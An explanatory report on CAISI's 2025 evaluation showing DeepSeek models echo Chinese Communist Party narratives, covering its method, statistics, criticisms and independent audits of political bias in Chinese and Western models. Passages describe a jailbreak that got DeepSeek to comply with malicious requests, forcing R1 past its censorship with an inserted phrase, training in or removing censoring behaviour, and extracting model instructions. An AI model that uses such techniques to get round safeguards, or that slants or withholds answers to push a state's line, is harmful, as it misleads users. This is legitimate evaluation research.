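# CAISI's finding that DeepSeek models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives

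## What CAISI was asked to test, and on which models

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit of the US government, reported that AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as a set of American models. The finding was part of a broad comparison of DeepSeek with its US rivals, and CAISI presented it as a possible risk to consumers and national security.

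A CCP narrative is a position or talking point that the party promotes, such as China's claim to disputed islands in the South China Sea. A model echoes a narrative when it states or endorses it in an answer. This differs from refusal, in which the model declines to answer or deflects the question. For example, a model that refuses to answer a question about the 1989 crackdown at Tiananmen Square gives the user no information about it, but doesn't repeat the party's version.

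CAISI's headline finding is about how often models echo CCP narratives, but CAISI also uses the term "censorship" loosely. The press release, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, calls the risk "censorship". NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on another Chinese model, charts the average share of CCP talking points that a model's answers agreed with, and labels higher scores "more censored". So when a CAISI publication uses "censorship", it may well mean that a model agrees with CCP talking points, though most readers would think the model stayed silent.

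### The centre and its mandate

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, which, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), worked to understand and define the risks of AI systems and offered guidance on reducing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name and purpose on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

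The same statement lists the centre's tasks. For commercial AI in general, CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Under a separate item, CAISI was to assess adversaries' AI systems for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence", the government's term for harmful efforts by a foreign state to shape opinion or decisions. The item's only examples are backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior. A chatbot that openly repeats Beijing's position on a territorial dispute is rather different from a backdoor, and the item includes no guidance on how to assess it.

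The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave more specific instructions seven weeks later. Two passages, far apart in the plan, bear on the narrative test. One, under a heading about free speech and American values, calls on CAISI to study frontier models (the most capable of their time) from China "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the results "as appropriate". The same list proposes deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk, and buying only models free of "top-down ideological bias" for federal use.

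The other passage, under national security, directs CAISI to assess the malign foreign influence that might result when American businesses and critical infrastructure operators use an adversary's AI. CAISI is also to assess how widely foreign AI systems have spread and the state of international competition.

Evaluating foreign influence is much harder than testing whether a model's answers agree with a list of talking points. A set of test questions with a grader can settle the question of agreement reasonably well, because it concerns only text. Influence depends on what happens to people and institutions that use the model, and on what a foreign state is trying to do. A high score for agreement is at most a piece of evidence about influence. In its September release, NIST combined the two tasks in a single paragraph on the mandate and wrote that the plan "directs" CAISI to evaluate Chinese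 models. The plan itself calls both items "recommended policy actions".

The centre has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By 12 October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Citing The Information, that story reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and that six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre.

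The centre's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists nearly the same tasks as the June 2025 statement. It replaces "AI" with "SI" and keeps the item on malign foreign influence.

### Scoring before the plan

American officials were grading Chinese models on their politics before the Action Plan called for it. In April, the House China Select Committee (2025) concluded in a report on DeepSeek that the company's model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". In early July, about two weeks before the plan came out, a Reuters story carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described a memo seen by Reuters which showed that the State and Commerce Departments were working together to test Chinese models.

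The officials gave each model standardized lists of questions in Chinese and English. They then scored whether the model engaged with each question and, if it did, how closely its answer matched Beijing's talking points. The models they had recently tested included Qwen 3, from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, and DeepSeek's R1.

According to the memo, Chinese models were significantly more likely than American ones to take Beijing's positions, for example by backing China's claims in the South China Sea. DeepSeek's model often answered questions about sensitive topics such as Tiananmen with boilerplate praising Beijing's commitment to "stability and social harmony". The officials also wrote that each new version of the Chinese models showed more signs of censorship, which they interpreted as developers working harder to keep their products in line with the government's views.

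The memo shows that two departments had a method and a result by the summer of 2025, and that the result pointed the same way as CAISI's would in September. But the Reuters story doesn't give the scores or the number of questions, so an outsider cannot check the size of the gap or the claim of a rising trend. One State Department official told Reuters that the evaluations might eventually be made public to raise the alarm about ideologically slanted AI from a rival power. That early wish to warn the public is a reason to want the questions and grading rules published, though not a reason to think the scores are wrong.

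Liu Pengyu, the spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, did not address the memo in a reply to Reuters, but wrote that China was "rapidly building an AI governance system with distinct national characteristics" that balanced "development and security". DeepSeek and Alibaba did not immediately respond.

### The Chinese rule, and whom it binds

The policy behind such answers is public. Its main text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. In an unofficial English translation, Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. It bars content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image,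 or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bars "fake and harmful information", and under a later clause providers are to increase the accuracy of what their systems generate.

A company could meet most of the prohibitions by having its model refuse to answer. Refusing to discuss Tiananmen, for example, would not harm the country's image. But the duty to uphold official values favors answers that take the state's side, so a developer unsure what the rules require has an obvious reason to train its model to give those answers too. This is an inference from developers' incentives; the Measures do not require a model to recite a particular position on Taiwan or Xinjiang.

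Under Article 2, the Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 22 extends the definition of a provider to companies that offer a model through a programming interface. Companies and research institutions that develop the technology without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. Services with "public opinion properties" must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Under Article 20, the internet regulator can have services blocked if they reach China from abroad.

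DeepSeek, which runs a chatbot for the Chinese public, falls under these rules. An American company that downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it in Ohio does not, but the rules can still affect the model it downloads. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it and take corrective measures "such as model optimization training". Unlike a filter on a website, training changes the model itself, so anyone who later gets a copy of the model also gets the result of that training.

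This makes the Chinese rule a plausible explanation for echoing. If a company trained one model to satisfy a domestic regulator and then released it free worldwide, the model would give party-line answers abroad even if nobody had set out to persuade foreigners. The rule is equally compatible with a government that welcomes that outcome.

### The seven models

DeepSeek releases its models with open weights, which means anyone can download, run and alter them. Weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training. With a closed model, users can only send questions to the developer's servers and receive answers.

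CAISI tested three DeepSeek models:

- R1, the model that made the company famous when it appeared in January 2025, with high performance at a low reported training cost.
- R1-0528, an update of R1 from May 2025.
- V3.1, from August 2025, the most capable of the three in CAISI's tests.

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in writing before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company built it on an earlier model, V3-Base, which had learned from text in several languages, mostly English and Chinese. The researchers first trained it on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Next, they selected good outputs and trained on those together with material unrelated to reasoning, such as general writing. They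 finished with a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. Based on this description, Party positions could have entered through the Chinese text V3-Base learned from or through the later stages, where developers shape a model's tone and conduct.

For comparison, CAISI used four US models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic. Only gpt-oss has open weights. The choice matters because the "four times as many" figure depends on how these models scored. Three of the four come from OpenAI, and none come from Google, Meta or xAI. xAI's chatbot Grok had been in the news that summer for praising Hitler, and MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, remarked on Grok's absence in its coverage of the report. CAISI's figures don't show how a wider range of US models would have scored.

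*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights rather than through the developers' own services. This can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of the other three. DeepSeek's own app may add filters on top of the model, and a test of the app would mix the effects of the two. Because CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, any party-line content came from the model. However, the scores describe what a business would get if it hosted the model itself, and someone who uses DeepSeek's app might see more refusals, or different ones.

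### One finding among nineteen benchmarks

CAISI tested the seven models on 19 benchmarks, or standardized tests, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen of them measured performance. NIST reported that the best US model solved over 20% more software-engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and that one US model delivered similar performance for 35% less money on average. It also reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the US models.

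The release's key findings cover the narrative test in a single sentence, under the heading that DeepSeek models "advance" CCP narratives. "Advance" is stronger than "echoed", the word used in the sentence itself, and hints at a purpose that a count of answers cannot establish. The adjacent finding is that downloads of DeepSeek models on model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Most of the release's case that the narratives matter to Americans rests on these two findings.

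Lutnick's statement in the release went well beyond the findings. He called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company, and the release says only that their shortcomings "may pose a risk". The full report is more cautious still. In caveats quoted by MeriTalk, it describes the results as preliminary, says the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", and states that including a model does not assert its superiority over any other. Critics who doubt the motives behind the report have drawn more on Lutnick's words than on CAISI's.

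Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* described CAISI's report as the first comprehensive assessment by a government agency of DeepSeek against the leading US models. It also quoted Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, who hoped the report would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

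## How the narrative test worked and what its scores say

Section 7 of CAISI's full report, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, covers the narrative test's method. NIST's web publications define the score, but the number of questions and the September percentages come secondhand from press accounts.

### The questions, the models and the grader

Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes a test of 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, with results in both English and Chinese. The questions were free-response, so the models wrote their own answers instead of picking from a list. This is close to how people use chatbots, but someone then has to interpret each answer.

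It isn't clear who wrote the questions, and NIST's release doesn't name any authors. The State and Commerce Departments had similar question lists by July 2025. CAISI could have reused them, but nothing in the release connects the two efforts.

CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself. In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later evaluation of another Chinese model, CAISI warned that testing a model through a cloud service might give different results. According to *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the public release of R1 diverged from other models on China-sensitive questions, but a version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. So a business that rents R1 from a cloud company can't assume that CAISI's score applies to the version it uses.

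Each question in the test has narrative flags, which are talking points that the grader looks for in the answer. NIST defines a model's "CCP alignment score" as the average share of these flags that the model agrees with. This probably means that CAISI calculates a percentage for each question and then averages the percentages. The definition dates from December 2025, but NIST refers readers to the September report for the method, so CAISI presumably scored the September answers the same way.

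NIST's web pages on the test don't specify whether a person or another AI model graded the responses, or how CAISI counted refusals. A refusal agrees with no talking points, so it would score zero unless CAISI left refusals out of the average.

### Scoring one invented question

Suppose the test included the question "What did the 2016 South China Sea arbitration decide?" In that case, which the Philippines had brought, an international tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights over most of the sea. Both this question and its four flags are invented:

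- The tribunal had no jurisdiction.
- The ruling is null and void.
- China has held rights to these waters since ancient times.
- The United States was behind the case.

Four possible answers would score as follows.

| Answer | Flags agreed with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the ruling and adds that China considers it void | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| States that the ruling is void and that China's rights are ancient | 2 of 4 | 50% |
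| Asserts all four talking points | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Declines to discuss the subject | 0 of 4 | 0% |

If a model gave these four kinds of answer to four such questions, its alignment score would be 37.5%. But half of its answers would contain at least one talking point, so it would be wrong to report that the model echoed the party in 37.5% of its responses. The distinction matters for the September figures because Ticong and Axios both describe them in terms of responses, whereas NIST's headline counts narratives.

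Refusals can also change the result a lot. If CAISI left the refusal out, the average for the other three answers would be 50%. If it counted refusals as zero, a model could lower its score by refusing more often, and so look less "censored" in CAISI's terms while telling users less. A study in PNAS Nexus, described by Euronews (2026), instead flagged refusals as potential censorship.

### The September scores and the "four times" figure

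Ticong reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading CCP talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese. The US models scored 2 to 3%, which Ticong doesn't break down by model or language. Neither Ticong nor NIST's release gives separate September scores for R1 or R1-0528. But in December, NIST called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested, which suggests that it scored higher than V3.1. Since V3.1 was newer, CAISI's results don't fit well with the July memo's claim that each new version showed more censorship.

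It is unclear how CAISI arrived at "four times". V3.1's score in Chinese is four times the US score of 3%, but the headline refers to DeepSeek models in general. nankezhou's blog post *Quality Check Report on DeepSeek's Output* paraphrases the figure as four times more often "on average", and an average over models and languages is plausible. V3.1 averages 8.5% over the two languages, which is 3.4 times the US average of 2.5%. For all three DeepSeek models to average four times the US score, R1 and R1-0528 would have to average about 11%. That would be consistent with R1-0528 scoring highest, but this reconstruction assumes equal weight for every model and both languages.

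A ratio of such small percentages also changes a lot when the lower one shifts slightly. If the US models had scored 2% instead of 3%, V3.1's 12% would be six times their score instead of four times, but the gap would grow only from nine to ten percentage points.

The differences between these scores are uncertain because the test used a limited number of questions. A different 190 questions on the same subjects would have produced somewhat different scores, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. If each question is treated as a single yes-or-no result, the standard error of the difference between two scores, p and q, is the square root of [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / 190.

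| V3.1 against a US score of 3% | Ratio | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, 12% | 4.0 | 9 points | 2.7 points |
| English, 5% | 1.7 | 2 points | 2.0 points |

Researchers commonly want a difference of at least two standard errors before they rule out chance. The Chinese gap is more than three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be an accident of which questions CAISI chose. The English gap is only one standard error, the difference between nine or ten echoes and about six. Even if the US score were 2%, the English gap would be less than two standard errors.

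These are rough estimates. Real scores include partial credit, as in the invented example, and all the models answered the same questions. Both probably make the true standard errors smaller, so the English gap may be real. But if many questions concern the same few events, the 190 questions provide less information than 190 independent ones would. CAISI's own error bars would be a better guide than this calculation.

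Language makes a large difference to V3.1's behavior. The model scored more than twice as high in Chinese as in English, so for an American business that uses it only in English, the 5% English score is more relevant than the headline. Daily Security Review inferred from CAISI's finding of censorship in both languages that the censorship is built into the model and doesn't depend on language. It is right about the first part, since the model's behavior comes from its weights, but not the second.

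### Objections to the method

The most detailed criticism is Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford, who develops uncensored AI models, objects that CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody else can reproduce or verify, and calls the work "advocacy research".

Developers can train their models to do well on published test questions, which is a good reason to keep the questions private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found that, on the benchmarks the company had reported, DeepSeek's newer model looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of them private, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. A company could similarly train its model to answer a published list of political questions well without changing the rest of its behavior.

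But this defense works better for coding than for politics. People broadly agree on whether a program works, so an outsider loses little by not seeing the task. The score on a narrative test depends heavily on the choice of questions and flags, which a critic would want to inspect. CAISI could publish a sample of questions with their flags and graded answers, and hold back the rest. It has described other private tests in some detail. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, NIST gives the number of malicious cyber requests in a private set, the activities they cover and how CAISI graded the answers.

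Even with access to the questions, people would disagree about which narratives are "inaccurate and misleading". The party publishes its positions, so identifying a CCP talking point is fairly easy, but judging whether it is false can be harder. A claim about how many people died in a crackdown can be checked against evidence, at least in principle, but whether an island rightfully belongs to China is partly a legal and political judgment. Some official talking points are largely true, such as the claim that China has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty.

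If the list were full of true statements that happened to flatter Beijing, the US models GPT-5 and Opus 4 would have agreed with many of them, but they agreed with only 2 to 3%. So either the flagged claims are mostly wrong, or the US models share the standpoint of the people who wrote the list. The scores alone don't show which, and the answer probably varies by topic. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, avoids part of the problem by being open about its standpoint. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) counts an answer as leaning toward China if, among other things, it describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". This is a more modest claim than CAISI's and is easier to defend.

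Grader error is another problem, and its effect depends on the kind of error. If the grader wrongly marked a talking point as present in 2% of cases, whichever model wrote the answer, every score would rise by about two points. The US models' true score might then be 1% instead of 3%, and V3.1's in Chinese about 10% instead of 12%. The true ratio would be about ten, larger than the published four, so random error of this kind is no reason to dismiss the finding.

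An error that affects some models more than others is more serious. The first answer in the invented example mentions that China considers the ruling void but doesn't endorse this view, and a grader might mistakenly count it as agreement. If DeepSeek's models describe Beijing's position more often than US models do, even neutrally, this mistake would inflate DeepSeek's scores more. The usual check is to have several people grade a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and to report how often they agree with the grader. This check would need a separate sample in Chinese, where the largest gap appeared.

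Hartford also complains that CAISI didn't test US models for American bias. CAISI's task under the Action Plan was to look for CCP talking points in Chinese models, and a test of American narratives wouldn't change V3.1's 12%, but it could change how we interpret that figure. CAISI could write a second list of misleading claims, this time ones the US government has promoted, and test all seven models on both lists. If the US models repeated the US government's claims about as often as DeepSeek's models repeated the CCP's, the September result would look like a general tendency of models to favor their home government. If they didn't, the case that DeepSeek's models are unusual would be much stronger.

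Hartford's complaint that CAISI left out other open models is weaker. He asks why it didn't test Llama, Mistral or Falcon, but one of the four US models, gpt-oss, has open weights. A wider selection would still have been useful. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, which also compared R1 with mostly Western models, includes the caveat that different baselines could have changed its results.

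### The repeat in December 2025

CAISI ran the test again in November 2025, this time on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that month. CAISI published the results on 12 December. The new version of the test had more questions and more narrative flags, and CAISI added Spanish and Arabic to the original two languages. For comparison, NIST charts the scores of GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528.

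Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, and with 7% in English. NIST describes the model's censorship in Spanish and Arabic as minimal.

NIST says the two rounds are "not directly comparable" because the December question set is larger, so these numbers don't show that Chinese models had become twice as partisan since September. The rounds may also differ in what they counted. The September headline figure covered inaccurate and misleading narratives, whereas the December definition refers only to CCP talking points. V3.1, the only DeepSeek model with September scores in the press, isn't on the December chart, so its results can't be compared across the two rounds.

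Comparisons within the December round are safer. Kimi K2 Thinking's scores in Chinese and English differ by 19 points. If the enlarged set had at least 190 questions, the same rough calculation gives a standard error of no more than 3.7 points, so the gap is at least five standard errors. This is better evidence of a language effect than the September scores for V3.1, and it comes from a different company's model. An average of a model's scores across languages would therefore describe neither its Chinese nor its English answers well.

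NIST also described its results differently in the two rounds. In September, V3.1 scored 5% in English on the smaller set, but the release did not distinguish between languages. In December, NIST called Kimi K2 Thinking "relatively uncensored" in English, where it scored 7%. The December description is more useful because it separates the language with a serious problem from those without one.

### Later evaluations without the test

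CAISI's next major evaluations of Chinese models reported no narrative scores. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST published on 1 May 2026, covers cost and capabilities in five areas, including cyber tasks and mathematics. That evaluation was the obvious opportunity to test whether DeepSeek's newer model still repeated party narratives and whether the gap between Chinese and English had changed.

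NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July and covers a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. It is broader, and includes tests of how easily attackers can hijack the model and whether the model helps with malicious requests. Its stated scope is "capabilities, security, and safeguards", and its key findings don't include political narratives either.

NIST gave no reason for the omission in either case. CAISI may have stopped running the test, or it may have run the test without publishing the results. Under the Action Plan, CAISI was to publish results only "as appropriate".

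## Whether other measurements agree

Most independent tests find, as CAISI did, that DeepSeek's models take Beijing's side more often than American models do, especially in Chinese. None reproduces CAISI's "four times" figure, though, and their results differ on how much of the behavior appears in English.

### Audits of R1 in 2025

The best evidence that the behavior is in R1's weights comes from Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*. They gathered questions from Twitter and Reddit, and had GPT-4o write others, about topics that censors delete from the Chinese internet. They dropped any question that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept only those that R1 failed to answer properly. This left 10,030 English prompts. R1 refused outright to answer 2.7% of them. For the rest, it skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favorable to China,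 so most of what the paper calls censorship is R1 echoing party narratives. For instance, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

We can't use these prompts to estimate how often R1 behaves this way, because the researchers chose ones that R1 had failed on. To measure that, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored more than 90% of the questions in 86 of the categories. These rates are much higher than V3.1's 5% in English on CAISI's test, but R1 is an older model, every category was sensitive by design, and the study counts whole answers, while CAISI counts individual talking points.

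The safety filter mattered because a test without one would count ordinary safety refusals as Chinese censorship. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the time on an older public set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese topics, because many of the prompts were harmful by any country's standards.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found much less than CAISI did. In February and March 2025 they asked R1, in Mandarin, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of censored Chinese articles. R1 gave no answer on 12 topics. On another 72, the topic's keywords appeared in R1's written reasoning but not in its answer. Neither happened on any of the 20 harmless topics they also tested.

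Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's own online service, so their results mix the model's behavior with the company's filters. Four of the 12 blocked topics returned an error message, which suggests a filter. Their keyword measure would also count an answer that used a synonym as suppression. The R1dacted team's high censorship rates came from the full R1, while the distilled models, which are smaller models trained on R1's output, censored fewer than 0.3% of the same prompts. This contradicts Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that the R1dacted team found more censorship because it tested distilled models.

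The 2025 study closest to CAISI's comparison is *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, by Huang, Lin and colleagues at Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University. They turned Chinese-language news stories into 1,200 general questions with the names, places and dates removed. They put each question to R1 and o3-mini-high in three scripts and used GPT-4o to check the answers for Chinese state propaganda.

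| Script | R1 | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese (mainland) | 6.83% | 4.83% |
| Traditional Chinese (Taiwan, Hong Kong) | 2.42% | 1.58% |
| English | 0.08% | 0.17% |

R1's rate in Simplified Chinese was 1.4 times the American model's. By the same rough calculation as for CAISI's scores, the two-point gap has a standard error of about one point, so it is barely statistically significant by the usual standard. The gap in Traditional Chinese is not significant, and the English figures represent one answer against two. The paper's summary, that R1 "consistently exhibited substantially higher proportions" of propaganda, overstates these results.

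The difference between the models was much clearer on a second measure, negative framing of the United States. GPT-4o labeled 60 of R1's 1,200 Simplified Chinese answers as containing it, and none of o3-mini-high's.

### The models of 2026

CAISI published no narrative scores for DeepSeek's V4 models, but others have tested them. In October 2026, Ozerov published Vals AI's results for hundreds of free-response questions, on a scale from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). The top six models are all Chinese, with R1 first and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash fifth. Further down, models from different countries are mixed, and three American models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, rank above the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro.

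Chinese models also sometimes criticized the Chinese government. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused and instead often endorsed official positions, so a test that counted only refusals would miss most of their bias.

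The setting changed the results too. When Ozerov told models that they were working inside a company in the United States, their answers generally became less favorable to China. Running Chinese models as coding agents typically had the same effect. An American company that uses a Chinese model as a coding agent may therefore see it repeat party positions less often than it would in a plain question-and-answer test. When forced to answer yes or no, models sometimes gave substantially different results, and they more often reasoned about what response was expected.

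The German AI company Aleph Alpha published a harsher result in September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech account of the study, the company put 967 hand-picked questions on topics sensitive in China to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Depending on the model, only 17 to 41% of the answers were balanced. The rest repeated official doctrine, evaded the question or refused to answer. Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70% of the time and the French model Mistral Small 92%. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, so it benefits when Chinese rivals look bad, but it published its method and sample answers.

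*Model Audit*, which appears on the project website of a research team led by Hannah Waight and Eddie Yang, has the most worrying result for English-speaking users. It ranks DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most pro-China of nine recent models in both English and Chinese. In English, V4 Pro called China's political system a "whole-process people's democracy", the party's own phrase. CAISI's low English score for V3.1 may therefore be a poor guide to DeepSeek's newer models.

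Some European tests looked beyond Chinese politics. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, quoted by the think tank CEPA, found that DeepSeek "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda" when it discusses Estonian security. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* covers models from ten companies and describes subtle steering on religion and culture. Both agencies exist to look for foreign threats, but their findings are a reason to test subjects outside CAISI's questions, which cover Chinese history, politics and foreign relations.

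### Whether each new version is more censored

The American officials' memo of July 2025 reported that each new version of the Chinese models showed more signs of censorship. The data on DeepSeek supported this at the time. China Media Project (2025), a research group, analyzed results from the non-profit SpeechMap, which had put 50 China-sensitive questions to successive DeepSeek models. In Chinese, V3 answered 52% of them completely in December 2024, R1 answered 30% in January 2025, and R1-0528 answered 2%, or one question. Most of R1-0528's other answers were evasive, a category that included party slogans. In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than R1.

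China Media Project suggests that DeepSeek's success drew official attention. By the end of February 2025, 72 local governments in China were adapting DeepSeek's model for public services, which gave the company a strong reason to make the model politically safe.

Later results, including CAISI's ranking of R1-0528 above newer models, don't continue the trend. In October 2026, Ozerov's list still had the original R1 above V4.1 Flash. However, *Model Audit* ranks V4 Pro as more pro-China than its predecessor V3.2. In *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026), a press release for its new tool for measuring bias, LatticeFlow AI also announced that bias had intensified. The evidence suggests a sharp rise up to May 2025 and no steady direction since.

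Part of the confusion comes from how tests score refusals. Aleph Alpha found that V4 Pro refused to answer about two thirds of its questions, which would lower the model's score on any test that counts refusals as zero. Vals AI's chart lets readers score refusals as neutral or fully pro-China, or leave them out, and V4.1 Flash's position may depend on which they choose.

### Whether only Chinese models do this

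American models also describe Chinese leaders and institutions more favorably when people write to them in Chinese. *Model Audit* put 828 political questions about the leaders and institutions of six countries to each of the nine models in both languages. A panel of AI judges then compared each pair of answers without knowing which language each was originally in. All nine models showed this pattern, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

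The pattern extends beyond China. In the 2026 Nature paper *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Commercial models described governments more favorably in the languages of countries with tighter media control.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) reports that 15 of 17 models took different positions on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, has a stake in the subject, but found the effect in non-Chinese models too, although the Chinese models' problems were particularly severe. In the most extreme case, reported in *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026), the French model Mistral Medium denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but in none of 10 in French and English.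 American models did so in 2 of 138 answers.

Two studies give different answers on whether the prompt's language or the model's origin matters more, probably because they measure different things. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) examined the stances models took when given 36,000 prompts to write about 60 political issues. Language mattered more than origin on Chinese issues, but origin was the better predictor on American governance and foreign policy. The latter result fits the finding that only R1 framed the United States negatively.

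*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* instead examined refusals and the length and accuracy of answers on 145 political questions. Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors than other models, and these gaps were larger than the gaps between languages. Many models therefore lean toward Beijing in Chinese, but frequent refusals on Chinese politics are more typical of Chinese models. The size of the lean also varies. Ozerov found a much larger gap between languages in Chinese models than in American ones.

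*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports a contrary result. It tested three Chinese chatbots with just over 100 prompts and found that answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The sample is small, and filters in the chatbots might also explain why the result differs from tests of downloaded models.

### Training data or deliberate tuning

There is good evidence that party positions enter models both through the text they first learn from and through developers' later training.

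Waight and colleagues searched a large public collection of training text for passages matching articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found such passages in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions. The team then gave Llama 2, an older Meta model, extra training on 6,400 state-scripted articles. The resulting model answered Chinese-language questions about China's government more favorably than the original almost 80% of the time. Extra training on ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect.

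This explains how an American or French model could repeat Beijing's positions without anyone intending it. The researchers think the influence on commercial models has so far been indirect and unintentional, and Fortune (2026) notes that the evidence doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

But training data alone can't account for DeepSeek's record. V3, R1 and R1-0528 share a base model trained on the same text, yet the share of complete answers in Chinese fell from 52% to 2% across them, so later training must have changed them. R1's habit of skipping its reasoning also supports this explanation. When Naseh and colleagues made R1 start reasoning by inserting a stock opening phrase, it gave full answers to 97.86% of the prompts it had censored. R1 could produce the information but had apparently learned to avoid doing so.

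Training such a shortcut into a model takes little data. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, with little effect on its scores in mathematics and science. A developer could easily add this behavior on purpose, or add it by accident by training on another model's answers. Aleph Alpha suspects that this accident happened with Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, which was trained partly on text from DeepSeek and Qwen models and gave the party line in 17% of its answers. Models trained on another model's answers don't always inherit the behavior, as R1's distilled models show. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a similar experiment, in which the company CTGT trained a new model on V4 Flash's output.

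More direct signs of intent are harder to interpret. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reported that instructions obtained from Chinese models varied by country. The instructions for Kenya and Belgium, for example, included avoiding political topics, but those for the United States did not. Models sometimes invent instructions when people ask for them, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of versions.

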